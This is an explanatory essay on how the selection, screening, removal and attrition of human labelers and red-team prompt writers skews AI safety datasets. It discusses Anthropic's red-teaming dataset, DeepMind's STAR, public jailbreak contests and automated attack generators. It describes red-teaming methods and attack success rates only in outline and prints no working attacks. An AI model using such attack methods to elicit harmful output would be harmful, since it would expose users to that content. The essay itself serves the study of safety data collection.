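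Three of these volunteers judged each sentence, which produced 7,200 labels, about 14% of them "ableist". After a majority vote, 10% of the sentences were labeled ableist. No comparison group labeled the same sentences, so these figures don't show whether the volunteers flagged more or fewer sentences than the public would have.

Even with a comparison group, it would be hard to separate the effects of the volunteers' motives from those of their training. Rizvi and colleagues gave everyone an orientation on the history of discrimination against autistic people, with examples of how a small change in wording can make a sentence ableist. A random group of students might have flagged just as many sentences after the same session.

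Caring about a group can also lower a person's flag rate. Under this dataset's guidelines, discussions among autistic people and medical terms that people used about themselves were not ableist. A volunteer who knows the community may recognize such sentences, while a well-meaning outsider may flag them as blunt remarks about autism. The assumption that committed labelers over-label therefore needs testing for each kind of content.

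It is also unclear how often such people turn up in commercial pools. The students received mentoring, research experience and credit as authors, but there was no wage to attract people who were indifferent to the subject. A contractor with a queue of mixed tasks has fewer chances to pursue a cause. This kind of self-selection seems most likely in small specialist datasets, where two or three committed people can make up a large share of the labelers.

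### When people can't afford to refuse

Many workers say they have little choice about accepting work. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes turning to Mechanical Turk in 2015 after an illness made it necessary to work from home. Kauffman writes "I had no meaningful choice" in response to some people's suggestion that the platform's workers were simply choosing to accept low pay. Kauffman is discussing pay, but someone who can't turn down a badly paid task probably can't turn down many unpleasant ones either.

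A worker in Qian and colleagues' sessions made the same point about harmful content, saying that many people don't care whether a task is sensitive and just want to do it and collect the money. Another found part of a task distressing but felt they had to finish it. An opt-in rule is also a formality for the 11% of American data workers who told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that refusing to sign a consent form would cost them their job.

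If every worker accepts every task, tolerance for harmful content can't affect who joins. The pool may still be skewed in other ways, because people who need the money are more likely to join. According to Kauffman, Mechanical Turk's flexible work was marketed to single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities. A pool with many disabled workers might judge jokes about disability differently from the public, even though such jokes had no effect on who joined.

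The same reasoning implies, uncomfortably, that a collector could improve the labels by paying people more to read what hurts them. Workers asked Qian and colleagues for $30 to $50 an hour for sensitive tasks, when one of them was getting $12.50. One designer worried that extra money would tempt people who are sensitive to such content to go ahead "without even looking back". Suppose that, on the imagined platform with the specific warning, higher pay persuades 60 of the 80 absent victims of racist abuse to take the task, and nobody else changes their mind. The pool's flag rate then rises from 40.7% to 42.7%, which is close to the correct rate.

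The correction may not work, since someone who takes a task reluctantly may do it badly. A designer who had failed to warn workers adequately told Qian and colleagues that more short and vague answers came in afterward. People who accept a task despite a warning because they need the money might answer the same way.

A less troubling approach is to reduce what workers lose by refusing. One platform representative suggested to Qian and colleagues that workers could choose between a harmful question and several harmless ones for the same pay. Refusing would then mean some extra work but no lost income. This would make consent more meaningful, but it would also let people sort themselves by tolerance again. The approach also needs a good supply of harmless tasks, which a platform may not have.

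How much workers lose by refusing is probably the best guide to which prediction will hold. DeepMind's contractors could switch to other paid work, and some did, so the pool that remained could have become more tolerant than the contractors as a whole. A worker who depends on one platform for rent has much less choice. However, most of this evidence comes from interviews with a few dozen people, and Qian and colleagues note that their sample probably overrepresents workers who stayed in the field. The most relevant people, those who refused such work from the start, are also the hardest to find.

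### Content that nobody mentioned

All three predictions assume that labelers know what they are accepting, but often they don't. Qian and colleagues found that workers assumed someone had checked the tasks for harm, while task designers assumed that workers would avoid anything they couldn't handle. One worker came across an upsetting task with no sensitive-content label and guessed that its designer hadn't seen it as upsetting. When a warning is missing for this reason, workers who share the designer's view of harm are less likely to be unpleasantly surprised.

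The people who rate images for Microsoft's Copilot chatbot had a more extreme version of this experience. For *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents showing that at least hundreds of contractors review users' requests and uploaded pictures. Their job is to rate quality, such as whether an edited picture does what the user asked, rather than to flag offensive material. Yet they kept receiving sexual requests, including ones to shorten a real woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, and some saw content that promoted anorexia. "I recoiled," one of them wrote on an internal message board.

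Someone who would never apply for a content-moderation job might well agree to compare pictures, so this pool may at first have been closer to the general public in its tolerance for sexual content than a pool recruited with a clear warning. Any such advantage came from failing to warn the contractors clearly, to their detriment. It may also fade, because people who recoil can quit and those who stay may grow used to the content.

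The Copilot ratings also have no separate place to record harm. Contractors were told to trust their gut reaction about which of two edits looked better. If a request is degrading, one contractor might mark down the edit that fulfills it best, while another follows the instructions literally and rates that edit highly. Both judgments go into the data as opinions about image quality, so a developer who trains on them can't tell whether a low score meant disgust at the request or a complaint about the lighting.

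## Who writes the harmful prompts

Unlike labelers who judge messages from a queue, labelers who write harmful prompts have to think of them, so they decide which harms a dataset covers and how often each one comes up. If only Ruth, the neighbor who rarely takes this kind of work, would have written about stalking, and she doesn't take the job, the dataset contains nothing about it.

A topic missing from the prompts is harder to fix than a biased label. In the imagined town whose pool flags 30% of messages instead of 40%, the collector could show the same messages to the strict people missing from the pool and correct the average. But relabeling the old prompts can't add a missing topic, however representative the new labelers are. Weighting can't add it either, because none of the existing prompts cover it.

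Suppose one adult in a hundred would think of a particular harm and be willing to write about it. A random group of 300 writers would have about a 5% chance of missing it (0.99^300). If such people are a fifth as likely as everyone else to take the job, only about one writer in 500 would raise it, and the chance of missing it rises to 55%. Hiring 600 writers lowers that chance to 30%. A larger pool is more useful for finding topics than for correcting a biased average, but it doesn't help if everyone who would raise the topic stays away.

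### Anthropic's 2022 dataset

The best-documented case is an Anthropic dataset described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It contains 38,961 attacks, which are conversations in which a worker tried to make a chatbot say something harmful. The 324 workers were in the United States, and nearly all came from Mechanical Turk. They reported enjoying the task. The instructions listed example topics but required none, and they encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for risk. Like an opt-in rule, this freedom to choose topics protected workers, but it also let them avoid the subjects that upset them most.

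Reviewers later tagged 1,000 of the attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, nonviolent misconduct (such as lying) and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were rarer. Workers may have avoided these subjects or thought of them less often, and the tags don't show which. Reviewers also used the tag "Other" a lot, so the workers had thought of harms that weren't on the researchers' list.

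The clearest gap is in requests for harmful programs. Ganguli and colleagues found none, even though Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code. This has little to do with squeamishness; perhaps few of the workers could program, or it didn't occur to them that a chatbot could. In their own informal testing, the researchers also found successful kinds of attack that are missing from the dataset.

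The workers' judgments of harm also went into the data. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies, and the worker, who had also chosen the subject, picked the more harmful one. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. It then trained a preference model on the choices from the 17,739 attacks on one version of the chatbot. On subjects that nobody raised, the model could only extrapolate from comparisons on other subjects. That might work for a new kind of insult, but it seems less likely to for malicious code.

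Only 115 of the 324 prompt writers filled in a demographic survey, so even the description of the pool comes from a self-selected group. About two thirds of those who answered had a college degree, compared with a third of Americans. Only one was Hispanic, and none reported being under 25. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check whether different groups wrote different attacks, or whether the most productive writers had answered.

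### How many writers a dataset really has

About 50 of the roughly 300 workers wrote some 80% of the attacks. One way to measure this concentration is the effective number of contributors:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of each person's squared share)

The sum of squared shares is the chance that two attacks picked at random come from the same person. If 300 people contribute equally, this chance is 1 in 300, and the effective number of contributors is 300.

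If the 50 busiest workers each wrote 1.6% of the attacks and another 250 each wrote 0.08%, the squared shares add up to 50 × 0.016² + 250 × 0.0008², or about 0.013. The inverse of that sum, the effective number of workers, is about 77. This is the highest value consistent with the reported figures, because any inequality within the two groups would lower it. If ten of the 50 had written half the attacks, the effective number would be about 36.

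Pay probably helped concentrate the prompt writing among a few workers. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so faster workers earned more. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused one fill-in-the-blank prompt with different words, which produced many similar attacks.

The concentration matters less for Anthropic's purpose, which was to learn which versions of its chatbot were hardest to attack. The main results held up after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual workers. A productive worker can also write about many topics, and workers typically chose five different ones for each set. But anyone who uses the dataset to estimate which harms people try to elicit from chatbots is relying heavily on the interests of about 50 people.

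### Assigning the topic

A collector can instead tell writers what to write about. Google DeepMind tried this in January 2024 with 225 writers, who produced 8,360 conversations. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that generated each set of instructions by combining randomly chosen elements. These included a rule for the writer to make the chatbot break, a type of use such as fact-finding and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. Writers still chose the specific topic. DeepMind paid them for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush.

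Weidinger and colleagues then sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources into 20 clusters by similarity. The sources were STAR, the Anthropic dataset, a three-day public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, and real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. The table shows the percentage of each source's conversations that fell into each of six clusters.

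| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Account passwords and security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |

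Weidinger and colleagues found no sign that writers with more freedom cover a wider range of topics. The Anthropic and DEF CON conversations also clustered around certain topics, though nobody had planned which ones. Each project used its own tasks and chatbots, so some of the differences in the table must come from those rather than from the people.

Assigned topics fill only the gaps that a designer has noticed. STAR has many conversations about race and gender because its designers assigned those topics, but none in the software cluster. The flagged conversations are an imperfect guide to what is missing, because users may flag an answer for being useless rather than harmful. Still, none of the three projects came close to matching the flagged conversations.

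Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery". They also had an AI model write attacks from 45 versions of the instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). This experiment measured whether attacks succeeded, rather than the range of topics they covered, and it involved no human writers, so it supports their conclusion only indirectly. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a low failure count in one area as proof that a model is safe there.

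### Writing about one's own group

People who have faced a stereotype may know forms of it that outsiders wouldn't think to test. STAR examined part of this idea by assigning half the attacks on each demographic group to members of that group and half to other people. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But two writers can succeed equally often with different prompts, so this result doesn't show whether members find harms that outsiders miss.

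*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people targeted by a stereotype write harmful prompts that outsiders may not think of. Its 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans look down on as less able. A pool of American workers would be unlikely to think of this prejudice. Participants based their prompts on slights they had experienced, witnessed or feared. One was a private tutor who had heard that parents in the area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. Several participants believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such pointed questions, but the study included no outsiders for comparison.

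Participants' distress rose sharply over the 45-minute session, and they came away thinking that others viewed their group less favorably. Even so, 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and some were proud to be protecting people like themselves.

Recruiting from the affected group therefore creates a selection problem of its own. The announcement warned of offensive content, and 117 people volunteered anyway. The researchers were surely right to exclude seven who showed signs of trauma, but this may have removed people who knew the worst forms of the prejudice. STAR recruited fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than intended, and so collected fewer attacks about those groups.

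### Who enters public contests

Some organizers try to widen the pool by admitting the public. In late 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, with the US standards agency NIST, ran an online exercise open to any adult living in the US. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. The organizers then picked the team for a second exercise, held at a cybersecurity conference, from the 30 highest scorers. The paper describes that team as diverse in background and discipline, but its members had been selected twice, first by their own interest in trying to break chatbots and then by their skill at it.

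*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered for a ten-day contest in September 2025, but only 217 were active. About 98% of the active players finished the introductory challenge, and about 34% solved the last one. The data on the hardest problems therefore come from roughly 70 people.

For the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly through a public web page. It used an AI model to grade their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers.

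Selecting for skill is the right approach if the organizer has already decided what counts as a failure and wants to know whether anyone can cause it. It is less useful for finding failures the organizer has overlooked. NIST's scenarios, for example, included making a film guide reveal spoilers, and a contestant worried about something else had little reason to pursue it. A challenge that Humane Intelligence ran with Singapore's government came closer to filling this kind of gap, because it looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

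### Prompts from old datasets and from models

Many developers of safety tests reuse existing prompts instead of recruiting writers. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of harmful prompts, and ten reused existing collections. They often kept the original categories of harm too, so a topic missing from an old dataset could also be missing from the new one.

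When a team writes harmful prompts from scratch, a different small group chooses what to include. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. One interviewee's team had built a dataset about social stigmas. They asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States.

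Models can now write enormous numbers of prompts, but those prompts aren't necessarily varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a model to write attacks and rewarded it only when they worked. By the end of training, its attacks on any given topic were about 62% as varied as they had been at the start. *RedTopic* (2025) found that, among existing automated methods, those with higher success rates covered a narrower range of topics.

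*HarmProfile* (2026) found that more capable models write about a broader range of harmful scenarios than weaker ones. The narrowing may therefore come more from rewarding success alone than from a lack of ideas. If so, developers could reduce it by also rewarding variety. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees had a model write prompts from a list of risks to get broad coverage, and added prompts written by people because he found them more nuanced.

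Somebody still has to decide what goes on such a list. In Kim and colleagues' study, chatbots made prejudiced remarks about regional universities that went beyond anything the participants had typed. The models had evidently learned the stereotype well enough to write test prompts about it, but a developer who had never heard of it wouldn't have known to ask for them.

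## Eligibility rules, screening tests and removal of labelers

A data collector decides which harms a dataset covers and whose judgments of harm go into it. Some kinds of screening can bias the pool more directly than an opt-in rule does, because rejecting people for how they label filters them by their judgment.

### Who may apply

Eligibility rules restrict who can take a labeling job by country, language, age, education or identity before labeling begins. The pool can be very narrow even when the written rules are broad. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people sort toxic prompts and chatbot replies into 15 categories, such as malware and adult content. Any adult with good English was eligible, and the recruitment form invited people from diverse backgrounds. But all 16 labelers were men from the same country who had university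 affiliations and training in machine learning.

Kou and colleagues consider gender unlikely to matter because they see the task as objective. Their view is plausible for a request to write a computer virus. But their answer key lists a question about funny things to put in a sister's shampoo bottle under physical harm and fraud, and a fan's question about whether the rapper Cardi B used to be a stripper partly under hateful or violent content. Women might have chosen the same labels, but the dataset has no labels from women to compare.

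Recruiting channels and equipment requirements can also exclude people, as eligibility rules do. According to an investigation that Casilli reproduces, Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, began rating Google's AI after a recruiter messaged her on LinkedIn about a "writing analyst" job. Someone without a LinkedIn profile would not have received that message. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on labeling, reports that about 60% of potential workers in emerging economies have only a smartphone, which rules out most labeling tasks.

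A collector can also use eligibility rules to bring in people whom an ordinary advertisement would miss. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary project to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The collector recruits only people with experience of online harassment, including forum moderators and people who have seen threats against a group they belong to. The collector also aims for a balance of men and women, with at least 10% of the labelers over 65. Díaz and colleagues expect this pool to have a higher proportion of women and people of color than the platform as a whole, and to flag more tweets.

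That higher flag rate is a bias if the labels are meant to represent the general public, but not if they are meant to represent people who leave a website because of abuse. Experience can also give labelers knowledge that training doesn't. For example, Munir and colleagues describe a study of Chicago tweets in which students consistently underestimated aggression that community members recognized.

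Quotas are a more neutral way to widen a pool, though they balance only the traits they cover. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes safety ratings for which Google researchers and their co-authors sought 120 American labelers, 10 from each of 12 groups (three age bands crossed with four racial or ethnic groups). They recruited 123, but 56 were from Generation Z and only 31 from Generation X or older. Equal groups are useful for comparing how people judge harm, but their plain average doesn't represent the country, because small populations count as much as large ones.

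### Tests before the work starts

OpenAI used a screening test to choose the labelers for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that the aim was to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful output. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

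OpenAI screened candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that might arouse strong negative feelings, and ranked several model replies. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with its researchers' own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this partly as a substitute for demographic quotas, which it said it could not use for legal reasons. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing score of 6, but the final choice was subjective.

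Three of these hurdles favor candidates who judge as the researchers do. If the researchers overlook a coded insult, a candidate who catches it loses a point. Someone who knows much more about a particular prejudice than the researchers could therefore score lower than someone who knows as little about it as they do.

An agreement cutoff can also favor lenient candidates. Suppose the researchers flag 20 of 100 test messages and require 75% agreement. A candidate who flags nothing agrees with them on the other 80 and passes, while one who flags the same 20 plus 30 more agrees on only 70 and fails. No one can fail this test just by flagging too few messages, though OpenAI's writing exercise might have caught a candidate who noticed nothing. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages would treat lenient and strict candidates more evenly.

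Screening labelers for agreement with staff doesn't necessarily make a pool too lenient. In the 350-conversation part of DICES, Google's in-house safety experts rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority of labelers rated them safe, and 4% safe when the majority rated them unsafe. A labeler who always sided with the majority would therefore have agreed with the experts 66% of the time and failed a test with a 75% cutoff. If Google had used the experts' answers as an entry test, it would probably have hired people who saw more harm than most of the pool did.

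OpenAI partly checked the effects of its own test by hiring other labelers from the same vendors without testing them. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the tested labelers did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, against 73% for the tested labelers), so the test doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform team. These results are reassuring about general preferences but less so about safety judgments, because most of the prompts were ordinary requests, such as for stories or ideas. Two people can agree that InstructGPT writes better stories than GPT-3 and still disagree about a racist joke. The comparison also doesn't measure self-selection, because the untested labelers had chosen to work for the same vendors.

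The screening test was only one way the researchers' views influenced the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they also wrote the labelers' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For the training data, they told labelers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so even a very sensitive labeler was supposed to prefer a helpful reply to a cautious one.

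A developer can also use a model to grade applicants. In 2025, Anthropic used one to score would-be red teamers for effort, skill and ethics. The model's standard for ethics comes partly from its training, so the judgments of earlier labelers can influence who is accepted later.

### Why collectors remove people

Some labelers click at random, misread the instructions or paste in a chatbot's answers. Keeping their labels can do more damage than a skewed pool of labelers. Suppose 5% of messages are harmful, each message gets one label, and 15% of the labels come from people who click at random. Even if everyone else is always right, about 61% of the messages labeled harmful will be harmless, because random clickers flag half the messages they see, and most messages are harmless. With three labels per message and a majority vote, about 24% of the messages labeled harmful will still be harmless.

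A share of 15% is plausible. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of 123 labelers (15%) from one part of DICES and 13 of 173 (8%) from the other, though not all of them were clicking at random.

Misunderstandings are harder to handle fairly. Díaz and colleagues cite a finding that 94% of workers on open platforms had work rejected or went unpaid, and note that unclear instructions are often the cause. If a collector's instructions confused labelers, removing those labelers wastes their work and may leave mostly people who share the collector's assumptions. It would be better to clarify the instructions and let the labelers try again.

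Machine-written answers are a newer problem, and OpenAI has already dismissed contractors over them. A labeler who pastes every message into a chatbot may produce consistent labels that mostly match the majority's, so a check for erratic answers is unlikely to detect them. The dataset then records the chatbot's judgments of harm as a person's.

In DICES, the reasons for removal included suspiciously fast work and giving every conversation the same label. To check speed, Aroyo and colleagues calculated how often each labeler took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds. Neither rule mentions identity or opinions, but the counts before and after imply that they removed 14 of 61 men and only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black labelers and none of the 22 Latino ones. The men may have rushed more, in which case removing them was right. But a collector who has balanced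 a pool at the start should check the balance again after removing people.

### Careless or outnumbered?

Many collectors judge labelers by how often they agree with the others, which requires neither an answer key nor a record of how fast anyone works. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" if it comes from mistakes and "signal" if it comes from people's beliefs and experiences, but an agreement score counts both as failures.

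Suppose ten people label 100 messages, of which 20 are clear threats, 25 are insults in a code that few people know, and 55 are harmless. Six labelers flag only the threats. Two others know the code, so they flag the threats and the insults. One person clicks "harmless" every time, and another clicks at random.

The majority flags only the threats. The six typical labelers agree with the majority on all 100 messages, the person who always clicks "harmless" on 80, the two who know the code on 75, and the random clicker on about 50. For each rule, the table shows what share of the remaining labelers would flag each kind of message.

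| Labelers kept | Clear threats | Coded insults | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 85% | 25% | 5% |
| Those above 60% agreement | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Those above 78% agreement | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the eight careful people | 100% | 25% | 0% |

Requiring 60% agreement with the majority removes the person who clicked at random and improves the labels on threats and harmless messages. Requiring 78% removes both people who understood the coded insults but keeps the person who read nothing. If only five of the 100 messages had been coded insults, the two who knew the code would have agreed with the majority 95% of the time and passed either cutoff. Agreement is therefore a reasonable test of care when honest disagreement is rare, but a poor one when the collector has chosen messages because they are borderline.

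Tests on real labelers show a similar pattern. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) used the 350-conversation part of DICES and a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom the survey's researchers had flagged as careless. They ranked everyone by three common methods and removed people starting with the lowest ranked. The first method was average agreement with the other labelers. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but penalizes people less for disagreeing about ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of guessing.

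The methods identified careless people best when Fleisig and colleagues removed only the lowest 2–4%. When they removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved away from those of unflagged people. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method ever classified people more accurately than assuming that everyone was careful.

These methods work well on people who click at random, but few of the flagged labelers did that. Most gave labels that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer will agree with the others fairly often. The finding about repeated answers may be partly circular, because labelers in DICES could be flagged for giving every conversation the same label. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that some of the flags may be wrong. Even so, the results are a good reason not to remove a fixed 10% or 20%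 of labelers just because they disagree most.

*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) reports an earlier test with more favorable results for CrowdTruth. It manually checked 60 workers who had very high or very low scores for labeling toxic sentences. With simple labels, the low scorers had answered at random and the high scorers' labels were mostly valid. This is compatible with the later results because the check covered only the two extremes. With more complicated labels, scores were lower overall because people made more mistakes and had more legitimate ways to read each sentence.

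### Tests that separate the two

Careless labelers make mistakes on easy messages that dissenters usually label correctly. Fleisig and colleagues therefore suggest using test questions with unambiguous answers, along with information such as when people worked and how long they took. In the imagined group of ten, the two people who know the code would get full marks on a test with equal numbers of clear threats and plainly harmless messages. The random clicker and the person who always clicks "harmless" would each get about half. The test works only if its answer key leaves out disputed messages, like the ones that could lower Dana's score.

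Díaz and colleagues describe an imaginary project that uses similar questions for another purpose, to keep out people who take part in hateful online communities. The collector rejects anyone who fails to label several clearly toxic tweets as toxic. This would also catch some careless people, but it is openly a choice about whose views should count, and the collector should describe it that way instead of calling it quality control.

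Another common check is to repeat a few messages later in the job. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an assessment of how researchers report on their labelers, counts this as a form of quality control. A random clicker will contradict their earlier answer about half the time, while a dissenter will usually repeat theirs. The check misses people who always click the same button, so it works best alongside test questions with different correct answers.

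Removing people who give the same answer every time is sensible after a long and varied job. Suppose a very tolerant labeler flags one message in 20. The chance that this person flags nothing in 350 messages is almost zero, and DICES also included dozens of conversations that experts rated as extreme. But in a batch of 20 messages, the chance is about 36% (0.95^20). On short batches, the rule would remove many tolerant people who had read every message. It would almost never remove a strict person who flags 60% of messages, so it would raise the pool's flag rate.

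Some collectors also remove items on which labelers disagree. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a study of explanations for AI predictions, the researchers dropped people who failed more than one attention check or gave every explanation the same score, then dropped any explanation whose scores were too spread out. That may be reasonable if the aim is to collect clear examples of good and bad explanations. In safety data, the same rule would remove many veiled threats and jokes about minorities, leaving few examples of the hardest cases to train a classifier on.

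Filters can exclude people who write text as well as people who label it. In interviews for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), one dataset curator said that quality filters had removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it was not "perfect English". A similar filter could discard a red teamer's most realistic prompts.

Statistical models can protect a minority view if they account for disagreement between groups. The method in *NUTMEG* (2025) can find different correct labels for the majority and a minority group, so a labeler who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group isn't necessarily rated as incompetent. In simulations, its estimates of labelers' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence. As the share of careless labels rose from zero to 25%, its accuracy on the minority's labels fell by about 4% on average.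 Some items also had too few minority labelers for the method to distinguish disagreement from carelessness. A method like this also can't protect the view of people who know a coded insult if they don't belong to any group that the collector has recorded.

The threat of removal can change labels even when the collector removes nobody. Munir and colleagues found that workers often hide their own views and guess what the client wants, because they can lose pay for disagreeing. The collector then sees high agreement, and no test can recover the opinions workers withheld.

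Outsiders can check a collector's removals only if the rejected labels still exist. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets, but only two were available with both individual answers and the labels of people flagged as careless. DICES was one, because Aroyo and colleagues had released the flagged labelers' work along with everyone else's.

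## Labelers who leave and labelers who change

A pool of labelers that starts out balanced can drift. Some labelers quit (attrition), and those who stay may start to judge messages differently as they get used to harmful content (habituation), grow tired, or improve with practice. Departures and changes in judgment can both lower the pool's flag rate, and a collector who looks only at the monthly average can't tell them apart.

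### Splitting a fall in the flag rate

Suppose a pool starts with 50 strict labelers, who flag 60% of messages, and 50 lenient labelers, who flag 30%. Six months later, 10 of the strict labelers and 40 of the lenient ones remain.

| Pool | Strict labelers | Lenient labelers | Pool's flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50, flagging 60% | 50, flagging 30% | 45% |
| Later, if nobody has changed | 10, flagging 60% | 40, flagging 30% | 36% |
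| Later, if everyone left flags five points less | 10, flagging 55% | 40, flagging 25% | 31% |

In the last case, the collector sees a fall of 14 points. To explain it, the collector can look up what the 50 remaining people flagged when they started. They flagged 36% then and flag 31% now, so five of the 14 points come from people changing. The other nine come from people leaving, because the 50 who stayed were already nine points below the pool's average at the start. In general:

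change in the pool = (stayers now − stayers at the start) + (stayers at the start − everyone at the start)

The calculation works only if the collector has recorded who gave each label and if the early and late messages are equally harmful on average. If the worst messages came first, everyone's flag rate would fall even if no labeler had changed. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* that the previous message can also make a labeler more or less likely to repeat the same label. Giving each labeler the messages in a different random order largely solves both ordering problems.

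A steady flag rate doesn't prove that the pool is stable. If the flag rate of each of the 50 remaining people rose by nine percentage points from the start, the pool would still flag 45%, even though most of its strict members had left.

The comparison also describes only the people who stayed. Suppose reading abuse makes half the labelers five points stricter and the other half five points more lenient, and everyone who became stricter then quits. The remaining labelers are five points more lenient than when they started, but the average effect on everyone who took the job was zero.

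Knowing the cause helps the collector choose a remedy. Shorter shifts may help tired labelers, but they won't bring back people who have left. Hiring replaces those people but may not restore the original mix. Suppose the collector hires two strict and two lenient people every month, and each month 20% of the strict labelers leave but only 5% of the lenient ones. The pool settles at 10 strict people and 40 lenient ones, because two of each then leave every month. It will keep flagging 36%, even though its size is constant and every round of hiring is balanced.

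### Dropping out partway

In online experiments, researchers can easily mistake attrition for a change of mind. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that many people quit online studies before the end, and that some versions of a study lose more people than others. Collins, in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, describes one of their experiments, in which 198 people gave their position on gun control, half were asked to explain it in writing, and those who remained gave their position again. Of those asked to write, 36% dropped out, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody left the other group. This made it look as if writing an explanation had made people more supportive of gun restrictions. Comparing each person's second answer with their first would have exposed the mistake.

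A labeling project could have the same problem if it asked labelers to write a reason for each message they flagged. Strict labelers would have the most to write, so they might be the first to give up.

Labelers can also do some of a project's tasks and skip the rest. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson had 170 people judge Icelandic blog comments on 25 questions, such as whether a comment was toxic, hateful or sarcastic. The mean was 113.7 labels per person but the median was only 27.5, so the less active half supplied at most 12% of the labels. (Anthropic's red-teaming dataset was similarly dependent on its busiest writers.) Participation fell for tasks later in the sequence. Labelers judged 981 comments for toxicity but only 342 for contempt.

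Attrition may not be the only reason for that gap. The volunteers were unpaid, apart from a prize draw, and most came through Facebook advertisements about the benefits of detecting hate speech and toxic behavior, so they may have cared more about those tasks. If the most committed volunteers stayed longest, attrition could have made the pool stricter, but the published totals don't show how the people who left early would have labeled the later tasks. Friðriksdóttir and her co-authors suggest giving each person the tasks in a random order. This would spread the losses evenly over the 25 questions, but the people who left would still be missing from most of them.

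Some attrition is preventable. Zhou and Fishbach halved it by telling people how much quitting damages a study and having them write out a promise to answer open-ended questions. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, cite evidence that higher pay and such instructions both reduce attrition. These methods are harmless when the task is a short essay on gun control, but when the material is graphic violence, a promise to finish could pressure people to keep looking at it even though it is hurting them.

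### Distress and turnover among moderators

Content moderators, who decide which posts a platform should remove, do similar work to safety labelers and often do it for months or years. One person in the industry interviewed for the study *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) describes "a very high burnout and turnover rate". But there is little data on who leaves, because surveys of moderators mostly reach people still in the job.

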